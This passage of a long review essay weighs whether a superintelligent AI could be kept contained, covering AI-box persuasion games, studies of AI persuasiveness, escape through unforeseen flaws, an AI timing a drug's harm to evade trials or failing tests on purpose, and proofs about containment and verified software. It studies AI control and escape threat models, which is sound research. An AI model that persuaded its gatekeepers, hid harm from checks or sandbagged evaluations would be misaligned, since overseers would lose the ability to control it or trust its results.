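Both sides of that exchange say little about what everyone else would be doing. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Workers have resisted new machines before. Textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. He admits that those revolts usually had only a short-lived effect, but many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be better at organising. He also doubts that the loss would be global, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. He thinks the greatest disruption may come from how people react to the expectation of powerful AI, possibly before it arrives. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt too, but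 think security services with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down.

The best-known account in which adaptation decides the outcome is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It compares AI to electricity, which took decades to benefit factories much because their owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy at a similar pace, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. That would give people time to apply ordinary safeguards, such as audits, monitoring, limits on what each system may access, and automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor would put many of these safeguards outside the AI system. For example, a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, but a mail filter may catch the fraud when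 the email arrives.

They deny that one system could become powerful enough to make an escape irreversible, which is the premise that makes a single barrier so important. They also see a drawback in relying on restriction, because keeping powerful AI in a few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, made a related argument in an interview with Howie Lempel (*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He thought the older arguments too often imagined a single system making a huge leap in ability. If progress is smoother, people should see small failures before large ones and have more time to build institutions. He didn't think this solved the problem. Governments have long known about climate change and still handle it badly, but they are better off than if the climate had changed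 overnight.

The main weakness in the adaptation account is that it does not separate the speed of adoption from the speed of AI development. Businesses may take twenty years to reorganise around AI while laboratories build much more capable systems every few months. A hospital can wait until it trusts a product, but a system that escapes from a laboratory does not need the hospital to adopt it. Slow adoption therefore protects people from bad products much better than from an escape. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that an escaped system would still face defences all over the world, and that ability on a computer is not the same as power over people. That may well be true of systems only somewhat better than human experts, but applying it to a superintelligence assumes much of what the two sides disagree about.

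### Survival and the quality of the future

All these accounts treat keeping control of the future as the main goal. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks there may be more to gain from improving the future humanity gets if it survives. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), which opens a series of his essays, distinguishes surviving from flourishing. Surviving means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing is how good the future is if humanity avoids them. In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) approximate the expected value of the future as the chance of surviving times the value of the future if we survive.

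Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that, if it survives, its future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Removing every threat to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising their quality from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat. In the illustrative model of containment, a much better barrier raised the chance of survival from 0.75 to 0.87. At 10% quality, that improvement adds as much value as keeping the chance of survival at 0.75 and raising quality to 11.6%.

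MacAskill's numbers are close to his own views. He thinks the best futures are a narrow target that people are unlikely to hit by default. A world like ours without its obvious evils might seem wonderful to us and still be only a small fraction as good as the best people could achieve. He adds that a world that only just avoids catastrophe is probably badly coordinated, and so less likely to flourish afterwards. This applies to a world that had to rely on a last barrier around a hostile machine.

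But the ratio is very sensitive to the inputs. With a 95% chance of survival and quality at 5%, the ratio rises to 361. For someone with MIRI's outlook, who might put survival at 5% and quality at 10%, it falls to about a half, which makes survival the bigger problem. Someone who thinks a peaceful, prosperous world would achieve 70% of what matters gets a ratio of only 1.7, even with an 80% chance of survival.

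The comparison also measures only how much there is to gain, not how easy it is to gain. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view, and he claims only that work on flourishing is roughly comparable in priority to work on survival. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, whereas engineers know roughly what a better container would do. His interim goal is a society that has very little existential risk and keeps many possible futures open. Containment could contribute to that, as long as the people who control the containers don't close off those futures themselves.

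### Whether this is the decisive time

The claim that containing AI will decide the long-run future implies something remarkable, that people alive now or soon will settle what happens for millions of years. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that such claims are probably false. He asks whether we are among the most influential people who will ever live, and measures how influential a time is by how much expected good a person can do then by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them.

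His first argument is about starting probabilities. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, and we know nothing else about our place among them, the chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Even with only a hundred trillion people, it is one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more probable if we are that influential than if we are not. By his estimate, a well-run medical trial with a barely significant result provides a factor of about three, and the case for a decisive AI transition rests on informal arguments. He thinks it more likely that those arguments contain a mistake than that we are so influential.

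Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's number is so small because this version of the claim assumes humanity will survive and fill the galaxy. People who call our time decisive usually do so because they think humanity might not survive it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, one person in 7,700 is among the million most influential people from now on. The starting probability that a given person is among them is therefore at least a tenth of that, or one in 77,000. Raising it to one in ten takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 8,600, which is still large but no longer absurd.

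MacAskill also argues that people's influence has grown with their knowledge, so later people will probably have more influence than we do. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing about most threats to humanity's survival and could have done nothing about them. Mogensen replies that if influence has grown this way, we are the most influential people so far, which is itself surprising given MacAskill's assumptions. He also finds the distinction between spending and investing too unclear to support MacAskill's conclusion.

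MacAskill was asking when to spend money, and his argument does less damage to the claim about containment than it first appears to, because later centuries can be more influential than ours only if there are people in them. His emphasis has also changed. An essay in *The Better Futures Series* argues that the course of the future could soon be fixed, which is much closer to the view he had doubted.

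### Whether extinction is the right worry

Some critics think the whole discussion draws attention to the wrong danger. Their complaints became more prominent in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His former colleague Evan Hubinger then said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade.

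In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) is more afraid of people using AI to hurt and oppress others. He believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that if he is wrong, people could fight back with other AIs of similar power. The first belief is the weakest part of his case, since an intelligent system can understand what people value without sharing those values. The second assumes that developers will have aligned the other AIs. His fear of misuse doesn't depend on either belief, and the prospect of AI-enabled coups supports it.

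In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objects more to how the debate is framed than to the probabilities. He argues that the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms, and that its leaders encourage a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are dangerous because they are so clever. Journalists then repeat a figure like Hubinger's without asking where it came from.

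This is a fair complaint about deference. Working at an AI company does not make someone an expert on human extinction, and a number given without an argument deserves little weight. But the industry did not invent the worry. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man was selling an AI model. If someone benefits from a story, that is a reason to check its premises. The premise that matters most for containment is that a superintelligence could escape a carefully built box, and outsiders can examine that themselves.

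## Why a useful box may not hold a superintelligence

Engineers could build a safe box if they wanted nothing from the system inside it. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never letting anyone near them. They call such an AI "safe, but useless". Developers want a superintelligence to cure cancer or invent things that people could not, so some output has to leave the box. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any channel that lets the system do good also lets it do harm.

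Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice. Suppose she asks it for a cheap way to take the salt out of seawater, and it replies with nine hundred pages of instructions. She understands the pumps and the pipes but not the membrane, which relies on chemistry that nobody has described before. She orders the parts, hires contractors to follow the instructions exactly, and switches the plant on. Alice made every decision, and the system only sent text to her screen. But the instructions determine what the plant does, and if the membrane has a second effect, neither Alice nor the contractors could have foreseen it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the AI has in effect acquired arms and legs, and "we call those arms and legs 'Alice'". The system did not have to manipulate her, because she already wanted to build the plant.

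This argument is weakest where it moves from "any channel can carry harm" to "any useful channel is unsafe". The chemist in the earlier example asked which of forty compounds was most likely to block an enzyme. The answer carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 40, or about 5.3 bits, and the worst it can do is name the worst compound on a list that she wrote. Alice's instructions, by contrast, come to 14.4 million bits at 2,000 characters a page, and nobody listed the possible answers beforehand. The chemist therefore gets useful help with limited risk. The risk grows with use, since a system that answers hundreds of such questions could steer a whole research programme, but each step still has to come from her list.

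The usefulness argument is strong for the great benefits that make people want a superintelligence, but much weaker for modest benefits. It also assumes that Alice can't tell a good design from a bad one.

### Answers that people can check

Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking a superintelligence's invention to working out what an alien machine does when its builders want to trick you. If operators can't evaluate an answer, reading it before they use it protects them only from crude mistakes. But some answers are far easier to check than to find. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take too long to be practical, yet anyone with a computer can multiply two proposed factors and see whether they give the right number, even if whoever proposed them is dishonest.

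In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It runs to about 17 million lines, according to the Chinese science news site 科学网's *AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), and the prose version is over 250,000 pages, too long to publish. The Lean community still certified the proof within a day. One independently written checker accepted it in under 28 minutes and another in just over three, 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (2026) reported. Mathematicians may need years to understand the proof, but they can know the theorem is true without trusting Claude.

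*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* proposes using a boxed AI in roughly this way, even if the AI has bad aims. People would give it only problems they can state mathematically and check its solutions with interactive proofs, in which a weak checker puts random questions to a powerful prover. If each round catches a false claim at least half the time, a false claim has less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving twenty rounds. This limit holds however intelligent the prover is, provided the prover can't predict the questions.

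People still have to make sure that the computer checked the right thing. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard warned about this eight days before the Riemann proof appeared, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI had released hundreds of mathematics papers in October, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage of Buzzard's that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could have thought the computer had confirmed much more than it had. A hostile author could exploit the same gap by altering one definition somewhere in millions of lines. To rule this out for the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean community wrote the standard statement in a separate file and used two tools to compare it with what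 Alpöge and Claude had proved.

The checker can also be wrong. Lean's own checker once had the kind of flaw that can let a false proof through, though its developers fixed it within four hours of discovering it. Using several independent checkers helps, but then people are feeding the proof, a 61.6-gigabyte file written by the AI, into software outside the box. A stricter design would run the checker inside, release a verdict of 1 or 0, and destroy the proof. *Relevant limited AI* grants that people might be able to contain a system like this, but objects that "nobody has yet stated a plan which could save the world" with one. That standard is demanding, since a one-bit answer about the Riemann hypothesis would be very useful to mathematicians even though it would do nothing about a rival's unconfined system.

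Most of what people want from a superintelligence is harder to state than a theorem. Nobody can write "this drug is safe" in Lean, because its truth depends on facts about human bodies that no one has formalised. A clinical trial can only partly check it. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction, the true rate is probably below one in a thousand, but a two-year trial can't detect harm that begins in the third year. An ordinary drug would cause such delayed harm only by bad luck, whereas a designer who wanted to do harm and knew the trial's length could make the drug's harm begin after it ended. Tests that work well against accidents may therefore work badly against an adversary, and operators who don't know the system's aims can't tell which they are dealing with.

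### Persuading the gatekeeper

Somebody must also have the authority to open the box, and a superintelligence might talk that person into it. People often reply that they could just keep saying no. In 2002 Yudkowsky offered to test this in a private text chat of at least two hours, with himself as the AI and the doubter as the gatekeeper. After two games he wrote out fuller rules, which he said he had already followed as the AI player. The AI player can't offer the gatekeeper anything in real life, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release it. The gatekeeper must keep talking but may resist in any way, including flatly refusing or dropping out of character. Neither player may reveal anything except the result.

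Yudkowsky won the first game, in March 2002, and the second, in July. He would have owed the gatekeepers $10 and $20 if he had failed. People then offered him stakes in the thousands of dollars, and he played three more games, won one, lost two and stopped. *AI Boxing* reports that Justin Corwin, another volunteer, played 26 games without a time limit, against people he had approached himself, and won many but not all. A third volunteer, Tuxedage, lost both his games against gatekeepers who had bid for the chance to play. One of them paid $300 and would have owed another $750 if he had let the AI out. By the end of 2013, Tuxedage had won three games and lost three.

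If the players reported the results honestly, even a single win in these games shows that people can be badly wrong about whether they can be persuaded. Yudkowsky's opponents had said they could not imagine anything that would persuade them, and a human then persuaded them. The secrecy also had a purpose, because readers who don't know what was said can't be sure it would never have worked on them.

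Because of the secrecy, it is also unclear whether the gatekeepers gave in for reasons that would apply to a real AI or only to a game. The stakes are uncertain too, because Yudkowsky's accounts differ. On the If Anyone Builds It page, he recalls the gatekeeper putting up the $20 and paying it, but his 2002 page has the AI player paying.

Nor can anyone estimate a success rate from these games. The five gatekeepers were volunteers, and even if they had been a random sample, three wins would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A strong outside reason to refuse does seem to help. Yudkowsky won both games for small sums but only one of three for large ones, and the gatekeeper who lost that one later said he had gone in meaning to be indifferent to the money. He also said he still supported boxing. A real gatekeeper would have a much stronger reason to refuse, but a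 real AI might also be able to offer an actual cure for a disease.

Other rules make the game harder than guarding a real AI. The gatekeeper decides alone and has to accept the AI player's account of any test, which no sensible laboratory would require. But the game is easier in that it ends within an evening and the AI player is only human. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

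Researchers have since measured how persuasive actual AI systems are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 12.9 points further. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that recent models, unlike older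 ones, persuaded people more than real campaign advertisements did.

In the same experiments, the AI lost its advantage over debaters the researchers had coached when it was limited to messages of human length, sent at human speed. A gatekeeper might therefore be safer with short, slow answers. But participants could hardly tell when their partner was giving them false information. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. The AI's effect on participants also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. This fading would do little to protect a gatekeeper, because opening the box once is enough to let the AI out.

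These experiments don't measure how often a committed guard would give in. The participants were paid volunteers with no duty to resist, and moving someone 13 points on a policy question is far less than getting a guard to break the central rule of her job. But the experiments do make it look modest to assume, as the persuasion argument does, that a machine could be more persuasive than a person. Yudkowsky had to ask people to imagine a machine more persuasive than he was, while ordinary commercial models are already more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversations about policy.

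### Routes that nobody has thought of

Yudkowsky refused to explain how he had won, and told readers to "respect the unknown unknowns". The more general argument is that a more able mind may find ways out that its keepers have not considered, so a box that blocks every known route may still fail. To a sceptic this sounds like an appeal to ignorance, because the keepers' inability to name an escape route becomes the reason to believe that one exists.

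People can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting how it will come about. A novice playing a chess grandmaster doesn't know which move will beat him, but he can be confident that he will lose. Grandmasters have a long record of winning such games, and a full set of pieces gives them plenty to work with. If the grandmaster has only a king left and the novice has a king and a queen, a novice who has learned one standard technique will win. Being smarter helps only if the position leaves room to use that advantage, so whether a box can hold a superintelligence depends on how much room the box leaves it.

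The critical flaws that Babcock and colleagues found in common containment products suggest that complicated boxes leave many ways out. The flaw in Lean's checker is harder to dismiss, because the checker's whole purpose is to be trustworthy. These cases give us strong reason to expect that any large piece of software has routes its designers missed, but much less reason to expect the same of a machine that can only light one of two lamps.

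Engineers can estimate how many flaws they have missed by having two teams search the same box independently. The more the teams' lists overlap, the fewer flaws are likely to remain. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15. If 12 flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two remain. If only three flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is 100, and about 68 remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If repeated tests kept indicating that a box had few undiscovered flaws, that would be evidence against the unknown-route argument, and anyone who refused to count it as evidence would be appealing to ignorance.

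The method only counts flaws that teams like these are able to find, however. If some routes are visible only to a mind much better than theirs, both teams will miss them and the overlap will look reassuring. That part of the argument survives, and no amount of searching by people can remove it. The best response is to make the box simpler, so that there is less for anyone to find, but a simpler box usually means a narrower channel and less useful answers. (The claim that no general method could ever verify containment is a separate one, and it rests on a mathematical proof.)

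### Whether anyone would use the box

Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers won't keep the AI in a box. They recall that fifteen years ago, sceptics insisted nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful AI much freedom. Companies now connect their models to the internet, let them run code, and offer them access to customers' email and calendars. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* similarly argues that businesses want "AI employees" that can act independently, and that developers are spending billions of dollars to supply them.

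Even careful firms can face this pressure. Two hypothetical firms sell AI bookkeeping. One keeps its system in a box, so the system writes out each entry and a clerk spends an hour a day typing the entries into the accounts. The other firm's system makes the entries itself. Most customers will pay for the saved hour, so the first firm will either let its system make entries directly or lose those customers. Each new connection is small and has a sensible reason.

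This argument is about what people choose, and it is easy to confuse with the claim that boxing can't work. The two claims call for different remedies. If no useful box could hold a superintelligence, a law requiring boxes would give people false confidence, and the safe course would be not to build the system. If boxes could hold one but using them is less profitable, such a law might be what is missing. Drug companies, for example, would earn money sooner if they skipped clinical trials, and they run the trials largely because regulators insist. The claims also need different evidence. A chatbot that reads email is evidence of what customers will buy, but not of how well a serious box would hold.

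The channels that make a boxed AI risky are also the ones customers pay for, so anyone who thinks a box could hold has to explain who would accept the loss of income. The loss is smallest before release, because a company that confines a new model during testing gives up some months of sales but can still sell the product later. Yet developers train their models on computers with internet connections, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out. No customer is asking for that connection during training, so it should be one of the cheaper channels to cut.

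## What the proof that containment is incomputable shows

The arguments that a useful channel could carry harm, or that a gatekeeper would give in, are informal, and better engineering might weaken them. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca and colleagues, gives a mathematical proof, which no engineering could weaken. The proof appeared under the heading "Containment is incomputable" in the 2016 preprint and "Total containment is incomputable" in the 2021 journal version. It is correct, and short enough to follow without any computer science, but it establishes much less than the paper's title suggests.

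### Programs that may never stop

A program is a list of instructions, and its input is the data it works on. Some programs stop, such as one that adds up the items on a shopping bill, while others run forever, such as one that counts upwards from 1 with no instruction to stop. The halting problem is to predict, from a program's text and input, whether it will stop.

Running the program can show that it stops, but not that it will run forever, because a program still going after a year might stop the next day. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (10 is 3 + 7, for instance). A short program could check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it finds an even number that isn't the sum of two primes. It stops only if the conjecture is false, so predicting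 whether it stops means settling the conjecture, which is still an open problem.

Somebody may settle that case one day. What Alan Turing proved in 1936 is that no single procedure can settle every case:

1. Suppose that a procedure called Halts always predicts correctly whether a given program stops on a given input.
2. A program's text is also data, so a program can take another program's text, or its own, as input.
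3. Write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Halts to predict whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text. If the prediction is "stops", Contrary runs forever. If the prediction is "runs forever", Contrary stops.
4. Now run Contrary on its own text. If Halts predicts that it stops, it runs forever, and if Halts predicts that it runs forever, it stops.

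Halts is wrong in both cases, so no such procedure can always be right. Faster computers would not help, because the same argument applies to any version of Halts.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues define a function, Harm(R, D), that must decide whether running program R on input D would harm humans. For a superintelligence, D is the state of the world. A second function, Control(R, D), lets the program run only if the result of Harm is that it would be harmless. Computing Harm must not itself hurt anyone, so the function has to predict what R would do without letting R act.

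The proof that nobody can write Harm uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs some program T on an input I and then, if T stops, harms humans. T is an isolated calculation that can't hurt anyone, so HaltHarm does harm if and only if T stops. Anyone with a working Harm could therefore use it on HaltHarm to find out whether T stops on I, for any T and I. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm is impossible too.

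Pérez-Acle illustrates the difficulty with a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and opens a safe if it finds one. To certify that the safe will stay shut, a checker would have to prove the conjecture. The program is neither intelligent nor hostile, and the theorem applies to phone apps as much as to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are rightly confident that nearly all of them are safe. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but their argument for this is separate from the proof.

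A companion result is that no general test for superintelligence is possible. If HaltHarm's second instruction is changed to "behave like a superintelligence", such a test would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from assessing a particular machine. A company can give its system a thousand hard problems, with an hour for each, and count how many it solves. The system might deceive the company by failing on purpose, but Rice's theorem doesn't make that problem any worse.

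### What the paper means by containment

In the paper, a machine is containable if some strategy stops it from acting when it would harm humans and allows it to act otherwise. A one-line Control function that blocks every program would never let a harmful program run, and it fails this definition only because it blocks harmless programs too.

A box also works differently from Control, because a locked room with no network cable limits what a program can affect without predicting what the program will do. To apply the theorem to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that its programming language includes an instruction that harms humans. Boxing is an attempt to remove every such instruction. If the attempt succeeded, the system could still simulate any program, including HaltHarm, but the harm would happen only in the simulation. Whether a real box could succeed depends on persuasion,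 hidden flaws and the other problems raised in the informal arguments, which the proof does not address.

### Programs that people can check

A developer also doesn't have to deal with every possible program. Suppose the chemist who wants the best of forty compounds has a small program that reads each compound's score in turn. The program starts by storing the number 1, for the first compound, and replaces it with a later compound's number only if its score is higher than the best so far. After the fortieth score, the program prints the stored number.

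This program always stops, because it goes through the list once. It always prints a whole number from 1 to 40, because it starts with 1 and can only switch to the number of another compound on the list. If each score takes up 16 bits, there are more than 10<sup>192</sup> possible inputs, too many to test, but this argument covers all of them. The halting theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because it only rules out a method that works for all programs.

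People can sometimes settle much harder cases as well. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty with "busy beavers", which are tiny theoretical machines that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. They reported that, for about forty machines with only five internal states, every attempt to prove that they run forever had failed. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining five-state machines with a computer-checked proof. But no single method will work for machines of every size, and six-state machines are already far harder.

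Alfonseca and colleagues say that restricting programs in this way can't help with a superintelligence, which would need a fully general programming language and information about the whole world to solve problems such as epidemics and poverty. This is a reasonable objection to verifying the AI itself, but developers could verify something simpler that stands between the AI and the world. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that checks each output and replaces any that fails with a safe default. The chemist's filter could pass on the AI's answer if it is a whole number from 1 to 40, and print 0 otherwise. As long as the AI can't alter or bypass the filter, only a whole number from 0 to 40 can appear on the screen, however intelligent the AI is, though it could still choose a bad compound.

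### Time limits and refusals

A filter can't check an answer until the AI has finished producing it. Melo and colleagues point out that developers can cut off a language model's reply after a fixed number of steps, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may still run forever. They would therefore put a step limit on the whole agent. With that limit, a checker can in principle settle any question about what the agent does on a given input by running it in isolation until the limit.

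Checking what a program will do within a time limit may be hopeless in practice. Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, a checker that is always right must spend nearly as long as the limit allows. The checker would also have to cover every input the program might receive, and an input of 300 bits, less than a line of text, has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible values. A time limit also protects people only if somebody enforces it. The Goldbach program passes a test of a million steps, but that is no evidence about what it would do if it ran for longer.

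The developer's other option is to refuse any program that comes without a proof of safety. Suppose a program runs the gatekeeper's procedure on itself, then does harm if the verdict is "approve" and nothing if it is "refuse". The gatekeeper can't judge this program correctly, because approval would make it harmful and refusal would make it harmless. But if the gatekeeper refuses whenever there is doubt, the mistake is safe, because the only result is that a harmless program doesn't run.

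In the journal version of their paper, Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods might work, with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". That rate counts both false alarms and missed harms, which have very different consequences. If the definition of harm is right and the proofs are sound, a gatekeeper who approves only programs proven safe will miss no harms, and every error will be a false alarm. Some false alarms are unavoidable. Pérez-Acle shows that any reliable set of rules must leave out some safe program about as long as the rules themselves. He also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the problem arises mainly with programs built to defeat the checker. A hostile superintelligence might write such programs, so the problem's rarity among random programs is not very reassuring, but a gatekeeper who requires proof would refuse the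 hostile programs too.

Monitoring a program as it runs is a weaker safeguard than proof. An observer who watches long enough will see every program that opens the safe, but only when it opens. Leaks are harder to detect. Suppose a program reads one of two secret memos and must produce the same public report whichever one it read. An observer runs it once with each memo, and one report is shorter so far. The observer can't tell whether that run has finished, in which case the program leaks, or is just slow. Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can confirm every leak, and that none can clear every program that doesn't leak. This is close to Lampson's problem of the program that leaks its customer's data.

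A proof about a program may also stop applying once the program changes. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether it will still be safe after its next change. He accepts that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system. But he concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing their behaviour, and he considers such systems narrow rather than general.

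His theorem, too, covers all systems at once. A developer could require a new proof for each change and reject any change that lacks one. This might greatly slow the system's improvement, and a rival who didn't follow the rule could overtake the developer. A proof about the chemist's filter would avoid this problem because it wouldn't depend on how the AI behind the filter had changed.

### Yampolskiy's wider claim

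Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people can't fully control advanced AI by any method. He asks how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that people can completely verify and control a program that plays tic-tac-toe. But in the worst case, he thinks they can hope for "Safer AI" at best, which he considers inadequate when humanity's existence is at stake.

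The case for this conclusion combines mathematical results with judgments about technology and risk:

| Step in the case | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| No procedure can verify the behaviour of every possible program | Theorem |
| No procedure can predict whether every self-modifying program will stay safe | Theorem |
| Nobody will be able to build a superintelligence from parts that people can verify | Judgment |
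| Humanity will eventually have to face a self-improving superintelligence | Judgment |
| People can't stay in control of a system they can't fully verify | Judgment |
| Anything less than complete safety is inadequate | Judgment |

Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction that "impossible" can mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated assumptions or that "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy aims for the first meaning, but the four judgments support only the second. He also observes that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable. That is a good reason not to assume it can be solved, but it doesn't prove that it can't.

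The last judgment is the most questionable, because it treats very different risks alike. If a barrier has a one-in-ten chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting fifty years is about 0.5%. If the yearly chance of failure is one in a million, its chance of lasting that long is 99.995%. Neither barrier is completely safe, but most people would think the difference between them matters a great deal. Yampolskiy's view is more convincing if the barrier has to hold forever, since any constant yearly risk eventually makes failure almost certain, and less convincing if the barrier only has to hold until researchers can build a system they trust.

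### Proofs about the barrier's software

Engineers can already prove properties of real barriers through formal verification, in which they state a property precisely and prove mathematically that a program has it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code. A kernel controls what every other program on a computer may access. A machine-checked proof shows that seL4's code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends such proofs for the infrastructure around AI agents and predicts that they will secure many vulnerable components but not eliminate every risk.

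Until recently, these proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would exit normally, with no crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes.

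This is useful for containment because attackers often use memory errors to get past a program's restrictions. The proofs don't conflict with the halting theorem, because they concern particular programs with limited inputs and a fixed amount of memory. They cover only the properties that Anthropic stated, so a library for unpacking files could satisfy all of them and still unpack a file incorrectly. EconoTimes notes that the proofs don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. They also assume a single-threaded program on one kind of chip.

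In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs of more complex properties for the software behind the messaging app Signal. One of these, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read older messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the properties to prove. The proof checker takes those 26,000 lines as given, so people have to trust them. They are few enough for careful human review to be realistic, but a mistake in them could make the proofs worthless.

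Tolmach and Klaus give an example of how easily this can happen. An AI system was translating mathematics into Lean, the language used to check the Riemann proof, and one step contained a deliberate error, the claim that if 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51 (the right answer is 45). The translation specified that x was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Similarly, if a container's network card is always on, a proof that the container leaks nothing while the card is off doesn't show that it is secure.

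A proof that a program is correct can also be sound while the software the program runs on is faulty. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, reports that fuzz tests on a verified version of the compression library zlib exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, which the program needs to run. For an AI container, the unproved parts would also include the processor's cooling fan and the chemist who can plug in a cable. Engineers could try to model the fan, but nobody knows how to write a specification for the chemist's behavior.

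## How containment could work, and how reliable it would have to be

Nobody can prove that a whole barrier, including the fan and the chemist, is secure, so the practical proposals combine several imperfect barriers, add alarms, and try to limit how much the barriers have to withstand.

### Containers that developers would use

Babcock and colleagues thought earlier proposals were too burdensome for any competitive AI project, so they sorted containment methods by how much they burden a project. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a new software library, and keeping an off switch within easy reach takes even less. Medium containment noticeably slows the system or the people developing it, and heavy containment makes the system much less useful. In 2016 they thought light containment was enough for the research of the day, but doubted it would be enough for systems with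 a demonstrated ability to improve themselves.

A container that is easy to use can be safer than a stricter one that frustrated developers may work around. For example, if a container doesn't work with the graphics chips that AI training needs, a researcher with a deadline may run the system outside it.

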